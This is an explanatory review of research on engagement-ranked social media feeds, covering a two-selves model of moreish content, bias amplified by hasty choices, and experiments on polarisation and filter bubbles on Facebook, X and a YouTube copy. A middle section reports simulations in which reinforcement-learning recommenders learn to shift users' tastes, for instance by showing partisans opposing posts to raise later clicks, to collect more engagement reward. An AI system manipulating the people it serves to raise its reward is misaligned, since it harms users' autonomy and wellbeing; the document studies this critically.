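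Lerman goes much further, attributing political polarisation and poor mental health among adolescents partly to loops of this kind running across millions of people at once. For example, people pay attention to those with high status, so teenagers look longer at idealised bodies. The system then shows them more of these bodies, and the comparison makes some of them feel worse. This is plausible, but her paper is conceptual and has no new data. It explains how such loops could contribute to these trends but doesn't show how much they do, and she acknowledges that researchers still dispute the causal effect of social media on mental health.

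Her argument about remedies is stronger. Companies often treat a bad feed as a prediction problem that longer user histories and better models could solve. But if reactions are a biased measure of what people want, recording more of them will not remove the bias, and a system that predicted them perfectly could serve its users worse than a less accurate one.

### Two selves and one feed

Engagement and value do not always diverge, however, and a mathematical model can help identify when they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a user as two selves who share one feed. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The deliberating self looks ahead, and the model treats this self's preferences as what the user actually wants. The platform in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it can observe only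 how long they stay, so any harm it does comes from misreading their behaviour and not from greed. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

The model has four main quantities:

- *v*, the value of an average item to the deliberating self while she is still interested
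- *W*, the value of whatever else she could have done in the time that one item takes
- *q*, the span, which is the probability after each item that the deliberating self still wants more
- *p*, the moreishness, which is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one

A session has two parts. The deliberating self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each of these gives her a net benefit of *v* − *W*. After that she would rather stop, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. With probability *p* she sees one unwanted item, with probability *p*² she sees a second, with probability *p*³ a third, and so on. These probabilities add up to *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the expected number of unwanted items. Each costs her *W*, the value of the time it takes. So for a user who opens the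 app,

Expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected value is negative, the deliberating self foresees this and does not open the app at all.

Suppose *v* is 0.3, *W* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.8 (all invented values). The user then wants five items on average, and they are worth 1.0 to her in total. The table shows what happens when only the moreishness of the items increases.

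| Moreishness *p* | Unwanted items | Total items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 0.1 |
| 0.909 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | None, as she stays away | 0 | 0 |

As *p* increases from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss from unwanted items rises from 0.1 to 0.9, while the number of items viewed more than doubles. A platform that raised *p* in small steps would see engagement grow each time until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the level of *p* that produces the most engagement leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. They suggest that this could explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

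People also stay longer when a platform finds better material, so that *v* and *q* both rise, because they are enjoying themselves. Session length alone cannot distinguish this case from the one in the table. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the feed with the most engagement can be worse for the user than the best available feed only if it is more moreish, or if it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second can happen even if the user has no impulsive self. Suppose that a repair tutorial takes two videos, each with a net value of 0.5, while a padded series takes ten, each with a net value of 0.05. The tutorial is worth 1.0 to the viewer and the series 0.5, but the series produces five times as many views.

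Conversely, if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best possible feed. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Between the two extremes, moreishness and value may rise together, as in a series that is both gripping and good. More engagement then helps users up to a point and harms them beyond it.

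An app's design affects these quantities, as does its content. Autoplay raises *p* by sparing the user a decision. A screen full of thumbnails gives the impulsive self several chances to find something tempting. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of tempting the user, at least one will tempt her 67% of the time when there are five and 89% of the time when there are ten. More thumbnails also make it likelier that the deliberating self finds something she wants, so the best number for her may well be more than one. In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues plot, the number that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number best for the user, although they also construct an exception.

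A reader might question two of the model's assumptions. The first is that a user's real preferences are the ones she holds on reflection, yet someone who calls an evening of videos a waste may only be repeating what she thinks a sensible person would say. The second is that she can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth. The people in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment were only partly aware of their self-control problems, and a user who underestimates *p* will keep opening the app after it has stopped being worthwhile. Her engagement can then keep rising past the point at which the model predicts she will quit, so in this respect the model makes platforms look less harmful than the evidence suggests.

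### Choices made in a hurry

If impulsive behaviour misleads an algorithm, an algorithm trained on hasty choices should be more biased than one trained on careful choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this for the tendency to favour one's own group in *Automating Automaticity*. They asked 981 people online to choose four films to watch from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger whose name suggested a particular race and sex. The researchers paired names with films at random, so the quality of the films could not explain a preference for certain names. Some participants had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and a message that this was plenty.

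Participants chose films recommended by someone from another group about 18% of the time. The unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if someone from their own group recommended it, and the hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for the same set of participants, whose choices neither algorithm had seen. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations an average of 2.7 places above the others, compared with about one place for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

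A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave a less clear result. The preference for own-group recommendations was 0.5 points among the hurried participants and 0.8 among the unhurried, and neither figure differed reliably from zero. The algorithms still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places after training on hurried choices and by 1.9 after training on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which reduces the noise and makes a faint pattern easier to detect. Sorting by predicted clicks then turns small differences in the predictions into whole places in the ranking.

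That explains how a ranking can be more biased than the people whose choices trained it. But averaging and sorting can also magnify a chance pattern in a small dataset. In this experiment the hurried participants were, if anything, slightly less biased than the others, so the evidence that haste causes the bias comes mainly from the first experiment. Even there, the 1.7-point difference between the two conditions is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure.

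Agan and colleagues also audited two of Facebook's algorithms. In a survey of 300 Americans, respondents said they thought harder about whether to add someone from People You May Know, which suggests new friends, than about whether to interact with a post in the News Feed. The theory therefore predicts more bias in the News Feed, and the audit found more there. In the United States, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race below posts by friends of the user's own race, even when the user had reported wanting to see both equally. Own-group posts from the bottom quarter of users' stated preferences ranked nearly as high as other-group posts from the next quarter up. In India, the researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims. They detected no bias in the friend suggestions in either country. These results are consistent with the theory, but the two algorithms differ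 in many ways besides how hastily people use them, so the audit can't show that haste caused the difference in bias.

This kind of bias can also reinforce itself, because position bias leads people to choose their own group more often when the ranking favours it. Agan and colleagues report early evidence of this "double penalty" in both the film experiments and the News Feed.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

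So far the user's tastes have stayed fixed while the system learned to serve or exploit them. Those tastes may also change when engineers reward the system for engagement over a long period instead of for the next click. Engineers usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain why such a program could gain by changing what people like. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, either because there is more material for them or because people with strong tastes react more. Suppose that a viewer with mild and varied interests clicks on one video in ten, and a devoted follower of a single conspiracy theorist clicks on one in three. If a month of well-chosen recommendations can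 turn the first kind of viewer into the second, those recommendations increase total clicks over a year, even if they get few clicks at the time. Ordinary engagement measures don't track changes in taste, so a system could replace a person's preferences completely and still score well as long as she kept clicking.

Carroll and colleagues showed this incentive in a simulation. Their simulated users began with similar tastes and became more predictable if those tastes drifted into certain regions. A long-horizon system pushed them towards one such region and earned 7.49 units of engagement, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted system that pursued only immediate engagement. When the researchers valued the same viewing by the users' original tastes, the long-horizon system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99.

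Initial tastes are a harsh standard because a viewer who came to love opera through good recommendations would count as worse off. Carroll and colleagues agree that nobody wants a system that freezes people as they are, so they added a second standard, the tastes users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The long-horizon system did worse by this standard as well, at −1.09 against 2.01. When the researchers changed the reward to include both standards, the long-horizon system still earned 5.28 units of engagement, and its score by initial tastes rose to 6.21.

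Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this behaviour user tampering and give a test for it. The test compares a trained system's recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two ever differ, the system exploits user tampering. The test depends only on cause and effect, so it leaves open whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone.

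Their own demonstration is also a simulation, with five invented users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. Each session consisted of 30 recommendations. The researchers assumed, based loosely on earlier research on social media users, that partisans who see posts from the opposing side become more likely to click on posts from their own. The system was given no information about this effect, but it learned to exploit it. With a left-wing user, it used about the first quarter of the session to identify the user's leanings. In the next quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the user clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this routine on the centrist, whose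 clicks could not be influenced in this way.

Both simulations made the harmful strategy available from the start, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The simulations therefore show that a system can find such a strategy without anyone programming it in, but not that a profitable one exists on a real platform, whose users have friends, jobs and other sources of news. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often systems harmfully influence preferences in practice. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a crude program that made random recommendations for a third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training produced tampering even though a safer policy would have done about as well.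 The result also suggests that a company might lose little by ruling tampering out.

Ruling it out is not simple, though. One proposal is to build a separate model of each user's tastes and reward the system for the engagement that this model predicts, so that changing the real user's tastes doesn't increase the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model would go out of date. Someone who became interested in politics for her own reasons would keep getting recommendations based on her old tastes.

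How much this danger applies to current feeds depends on how companies train them. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta on long-horizon methods. X's published formula ranks each post by the reactions it is predicted to get, which makes it short-sighted in their sense. This protects users only partly, because the short-sighted system in their simulation also shifted users' tastes, though by less.

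### Does the wish to keep users prevent this?

Defenders of platforms can reply that a company profits only while people keep coming back, so it should want them to leave each session without regrets. Many platforms do survey users about their satisfaction.

Good evidence supports part of this reply. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop of experts from industry and academia, who checked each of their claims against public evidence. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes users more likely to return. But retention rises further when a platform also uses other signals, such as estimates of an item's quality or surveys that ask users whether they want to see a particular post. A company can therefore benefit commercially from using people's considered judgements, at least when it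 combines them with engagement data.

Still, a company's interest in retention protects users less than the reply suggests. In the two-selves model, the user returns as long as a visit is worth anything to her. At *p* = 0.9, she keeps coming back for a tenth of the value she could have had. A platform that aimed only to retain her would avoid the point at which she quits, but it would have no reason to go back to *p* = 0.

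The protection is even weaker if the user would lose something by quitting. Kleinberg and colleagues do not include such a loss, but it is easy to add to the example. Suppose quitting would cut the user off from her friends, a loss of 0.5 per visit. She will then tolerate a visit worth as little as −0.5, which allows for 15 unwanted items instead of 10. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study were in a similar position. They would have paid to have TikTok deactivated for everyone, but did not want to be the only ones to leave.

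Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, extend this point to the whole market. Even users who are willing to leave a dominant network have few real alternatives, because its main rivals also rely on advertising and so have the same incentives. TikTok's arrival forced competitors to change, but they mostly copied its more effective way of maximising engagement. According to Cooper and Arnao, TikTok's own ranking has two key metrics, the time people spend on the app and whether they continue to use it. So TikTok does aim to retain users, but it also aims to increase the time they spend, and unwanted items help it do that.

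Companies' practices have also been mixed. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time fits the reply, although watch time is also a form of engagement. Facebook's decision not to demote posts that its users had rated "bad for the world" counts against the reply.

Cooper and Arnao report that platforms give surveys far less weight in ranking than predicted engagement because surveys yield so little data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the few answers available to find out when engagement can be trusted. A platform could ask people how long they meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. In the worked example, users would report wanting five items and the records would show 14. From the nine extra items, the platform could infer that *p* is 0.9. It could also track how many people open the app, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a sign of moreish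 content. Or it could insert a reminder to take a break. If many people then leave, the deliberating self had probably already had enough.

General questions about satisfaction are less useful for this purpose. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, changes to ranking can alter how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment, but they seldom have a large effect on overall satisfaction, well-being or polarisation. This finding is some evidence against the claim that engagement-based ranking causes widespread unhappiness. It also means that steady satisfaction scores don't prove a company's users have no regrets, because the scores might have stayed steady even if users had regrets.

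## What do experiments show when the feed is changed?

Researchers can measure how a feed affects what people think and feel by giving similar people different feeds and comparing the results. Companies can't learn this from satisfaction scores. Since 2020, researchers have run these experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X and a copy of YouTube. Most test one of two popular claims. The first is that ranking for engagement fills feeds with hostility and makes political opponents dislike each other more. The second is that feeds trap people in their own views.

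### Does ranking favour hostile posts?

Rathje and colleagues found that people share posts about the opposing side more than other posts, but that does not show that ranking promotes hostility, because users may simply follow angry accounts. To account for this, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension hid the tweets during collection. Each user then answered questions about both sets, shuffled together.

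The ranked tweets scored 0.47 standard deviations (SD) higher than the chronological ones for anger and 0.24 SD higher for hostility towards political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 SD would move a tweet from the middle to about the 59th percentile.

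The ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about the opposing side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked tweets would make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test how well their rankings retain users, and pleasant feelings should bring users back. The increase in anger is some evidence against the idea that platforms will avoid unpleasant feeds in order to keep their users.

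Users in the audit also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 SD, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the political tweets in the chronological set. In Twitter's internal tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. That extra time may have come from the non-political tweets, which users liked better, so the data don't show that the company was profiting from political tweets that users did not want.

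Participants in the study by Milli and colleagues reported their reactions to about twenty tweets, on a single occasion, straight after reading them. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, because years of ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what their favourite accounts posted. The study may therefore have underestimated how much hostility ranking adds in the long run.

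### Ranking by what people say they want

If ranking by engagement selects political tweets that people dislike, a platform could rank by what users say they want instead. Milli and colleagues simulated this using users' answers, which they had already collected. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the user did not, then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets.

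The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's ranking, and it was less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about either party did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

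Agan and colleagues had found the reverse on Facebook, where stated preferences favoured the user's own race or religion less than engagement did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may, on reflection, endorse political favouritism but not racial favouritism. Someone embarrassed about ignoring a post by a friend of another race may not be embarrassed about avoiding the other party. But a quick yes or no to each of twenty tweets is a weak test of reflection, and confirmation bias can influence a deliberate answer as easily as a click.

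The small pool of tweets may also have exaggerated the favouritism. Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Milli and colleagues tried a variant that still followed the user's stated preferences but broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. This is a promising compromise, though someone at the company would have to decide what counts as hostile. Nobody in the study used either feed, so the simulation cannot show whether people would have stayed on Twitter or felt better after a month.

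### Moving hostile posts up and down

To learn whether hostile posts affect people after they finish reading, researchers have to change what people see for some time. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which studied X users during the 2024 presidential campaign without the company's help. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds before they appeared.

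The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how a language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, opposition to bipartisanship and biased treatment of political facts. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. About a tenth of the posts participants normally saw met this standard.

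The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then intervened for a week. In one experiment with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for about half of the participants and left the others' feeds alone. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added about eleven hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds and matched to the reader's politics.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these differences to about three years' change in how Americans feel about the other party. The comparison makes a small movement on a 100-point scale sound large, and the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs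 from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

The extension cut one group's exposure to hostile posts by 91% and raised the other's by only 23%, yet the two groups' feelings changed by similar amounts. Perhaps a few hostile posts near the top of the feed cause most of the effect, or perhaps the estimates are too imprecise to compare.

In short questionnaires inside the feed, participants also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when the extension demoted hostile posts, and about 5 points more when it added them. The survey the day after the week-long experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so these changes probably faded quickly. Nobody knows how long the warmer or colder feelings towards the other party lasted, because that survey was too early to show it.

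Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The extension deleted nothing, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team was cautious about deletion because of possible concerns about censorship.

In the preprint, neither change had a significant effect on the time people spent on X or on how often they posted, replied, liked or reposted. That is encouraging for anyone who wants platforms to demote hostile posts, but a study of this size can miss losses that a company with millions of users could detect. Engagement on Facebook did fall when the company demoted posts that users considered bad for the world.

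The experiment shows how hostile posts affect people, but not how many of those posts appear because of X's ranking, since every control group kept X's ordinary feed. Political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile posts got no more than other political posts. A system that ranks by engagement may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because they are political.

### Do people live in filter bubbles?

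In a filter bubble, personalised ranking shows someone mostly what she already agrees with. The term echo chamber is broader and covers anyone who hears mainly from her own side for any reason, including her choice of friends. Confirmation bias could contribute to both.

The best data on how common echo chambers are come from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which gave academics unusual access during the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), one of the resulting studies, covered the feeds of all active adult Facebook users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of her feed from friends, pages and groups on her own political side, and 14.7% from the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear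 leaning.

These feeds lean toward like-minded sources, but few contain nothing else. About one in five users (20.6%) got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and the share was nearly the same among people who used Facebook every day. The figures include everything a source posts, so a recipe from a conservative aunt counts as like-minded content for a conservative user. Political posts made up only about 7% of the median user's feed.

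Nyhan and colleagues then ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting users. For three months around the election, Facebook demoted all content from like-minded sources in the treatment group's feeds. The share of like-minded content fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Treated users also saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. Most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning, and content from the other side increased only modestly.

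The researchers then measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. None changed detectably, and the study was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. Participants did become more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that demand for such posts does not come only from the feed.

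The experiment reduced like-minded content and did not test an increase, partly for ethical reasons. Most participants had also probably used Facebook for years before it began. If like-minded feeds had hardened their views long before 2020, three months of a more mixed feed might be too little to soften them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against reducing like-minded content as a quick remedy than against echo chambers as an original cause.

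In a related experiment, Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton University, and his colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers again found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a podcast summary of the project, adds that reducing reshared posts did not change attitudes either.

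Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in 2024, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that Meta had introduced emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit untrustworthy news. So for part of the trial, Guess and colleagues were comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. This most weakens the finding that people saw more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, since the result might have been different in an ordinary month. It weakens the findings on attitudes less, because attitudes did not change even though the two feeds still differed a great deal in what they contained and how long people used them.

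The emergency changes presumably reached both groups in Nyhan and colleagues' trial, so the comparison between them is still valid, but the like-minded posts may have been milder than usual. Facebook has since made news less visible, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), so results from 2020 may describe today's feed poorly.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

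A stronger version of the bubble claim is that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both versions in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They ran four experiments with 8,883 participants on a website they built to look like YouTube, using real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage.

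In the first three experiments, each participant watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just seen and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed. Participants could skip ahead after 30 seconds, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

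Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Random choice would have produced a shift of about 12 points, because more videos from one side were on offer. People also mildly preferred their own side. In every condition, they watched about 4 to 5 points more like-minded videos than they would have by choosing at random. The true preference may be stronger, because they could not always judge a video's politics from its thumbnail and channel name.

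The slanted recommendations hardly changed people's policy attitudes. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum wage experiments, in which conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The opening video had a clearer effect on moderates, so a single video could persuade people and the questionnaire was sensitive enough to detect it, but changing the mix of later recommendations added little.

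Liu and colleagues found no sign of a rabbit hole in the recommendations they collected. After an extreme video, YouTube's suggestions were on average slightly more moderate. They therefore had to build their own sequences of increasingly extreme videos for the fourth experiment, and these also did not substantially change attitudes. However, YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, before they collected any data, so an earlier version of the system may have behaved differently.

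Twenty-three minutes is a short time in which to radicalise anyone, but Liu and colleagues point out that participants in comparable experiments typically see persuasive material for under two minutes, and that some of those experiments do change political attitudes. Their experiment is therefore fair evidence against the claim that a slanted feed quickly converts ordinary viewers. It doesn't test the effects of five years of daily viewing, or the effects on the small minority who already watch extremist channels. Other studies that Liu and colleagues review found that viewers often reach those channels through subscriptions and links on other websites, so recommendations only partly explain why people watch them.

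### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took a ranking algorithm away from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and about three-quarters of the 4,965 American participants had been using the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks. Some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used.

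Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right. Among 1,206 people who had started with the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed became 5.5 percentage points more likely than the others to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. A combined index of these opinions moved by 0.12 standard deviations.

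Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which could be chance. That comparison had three times as many participants, so an effect as large as the first would have been detectable. Neither change had a measurable effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation.

Several hundred participants also recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. The results do not show that anyone at X intended to favour conservative posts, although Musk publicly endorsed Trump about a year after the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content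 after its introduction in 2016, before Musk bought the company.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the one-way effect by changes in whom people follow. Participants who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and posts from those accounts still appear in the chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off. Consistent with this, the chronological feeds of people assigned to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed with the chronological setting. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, since their participants lost the algorithm's ranking but still followed the same accounts.

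The asymmetry could also arise because people who chose a chronological feed respond to a new feed differently from everyone else. The ranked feed is X's default, so they had deliberately switched away from it. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they had no measure of traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one.

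The ranked feed raised the conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%, which does not fit the idea that the algorithm shuts out the other side's views. However, it promoted activists on the user's own side more strongly in both camps. The change in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly. If so, ranking on X reinforced or extended views that some users were already inclined to hold, and had little effect on the views of Democrats.

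### Why the results differ

| Study | Change to the feed | Exposure | Political opinions | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked tweets compared with the newest ones | About 20 tweets | Not tested | Colder straight after reading |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1 week | Not the main outcome | About 2 degrees warmer or colder |
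| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | Up to 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided video recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Little or no change | No consistent change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative | No detectable change |
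| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Length of exposure explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. Liu and colleagues' sessions may well have been too short to show an effect, but the longest trials found no effect either, while one week changed feelings on X. The timing of the questions matters more. Reducing hostile posts warmed people's feelings by 3.2 degrees when Piccardi and colleagues asked them inside the feed, and by 2.1 degrees in the survey afterwards. Milli and colleagues asked immediately after each tweet, when any effect should be strongest.

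Gauthier and colleagues changed opinions but not feelings in their experiment, so feelings are not always easier to change. They suggest that party loyalty and dislike of the other side change little over short periods, while views about a current investigation or a distant war are easier to influence. Yet Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings within a week, by altering the posts most likely to affect them. An expert whom Science Media Centre Spain quoted on that study similarly said that, in the wider literature, changing people's exposure to different ideologies often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect.

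Showing people more posts from the other political side does not reliably reduce polarisation, because those posts may be patient explanations or insults. Measuring exposure only by the author's politics does not distinguish between the two. Piccardi and colleagues cite two earlier field experiments that increased this exposure, and one reduced polarisation while the other increased it.

The results are also closer in size than they appear. The 0.12 SD shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X would move a person in the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on Facebook, but a slightly smaller effect could have gone undetected. Part of the apparent conflict between a "positive" trial and a "null" one is that a small effect was statistically significant in the first, while similar effects might not have been in the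 second.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether change more than the ranking, because leaving also removes the accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 trial in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. That is consistent with their account of why switching off an algorithm alone does so little. But people who leave Facebook also stop seeing its news and arguments and spend an hour less on it each day, so the trial cannot show which of these changes reduced polarisation.

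### Effects that pass between people

All of these trials compare people within one society, so they can't measure effects that reach everyone equally. Suppose politicians learn to write harsher posts because ranking rewards them, which cools everyone's feelings towards the other party by 5 degrees, and that using the ranked feed cools a person's feelings by 2 degrees more. (Both figures are invented.) A trial would compare people who had cooled by 7 degrees with people who had cooled by 5, and would measure an effect of 2 degrees, even though ranking had cooled the first group by 7.

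*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how such effects could spread. In the model, creators adjust their opinions towards those of the audience the recommender sends them, users shift towards the creators they see, and friends influence one another. When the recommender always offers users the closest match to their current opinions, the creators drift into separate clusters.

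The model is built on the assumption that people engage most with what they already agree with, so it shows how confirmation bias could divide a public through its creators, but not that this has happened. Liu and colleagues' participants only mildly preferred their own side, which suggests that the real tendency may be weaker than in such models.

The recommender system can also adapt to an intervention, as it apparently did in Luo and colleagues' experiment with sleep reminders. A one-week trial leaves little time for this, so it could miss an effect's later growth, or its disappearance as the algorithm compensates.

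Lerman's argument about polarisation depends partly on an effect at this level, in which users who see hostile posts rewarded learn to write more of them. Individual trials cannot refute it, but they give it little direct support, and the size of an effect that no trial can detect is easy to overstate. The invented 5 degrees could just as well be zero, or have the opposite sign if a public tired of hostility began to reward politicians for restraint.

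### How much of each claim survives?

The evidence supports only a weak version of the claim that feeds trap people in their own views. Most Facebook users saw far more from their own side than from the other, but research that Liu and colleagues cite found that personalised ranking accounts for only a minority of that imbalance. Much of the rest presumably comes from users' own choices of friends, pages and groups. Making the feed less one-sided for three months had no detectable effect on people's attitudes, and making it more one-sided for 23 minutes had very little. One-sided feeds could still affect people who are exposed to them for a long time from early in life, or people who are already close to extremism, but no one has properly tested either possibility.

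In the experiment on X, the algorithm moved opinions only towards conservative positions, whereas a filter bubble would have pushed Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right. This gives more reason to worry about a feed that leans in one direction than about one that reinforces each user's existing views. Part of the algorithm's influence seems to have lasted through the accounts that people chose to follow.

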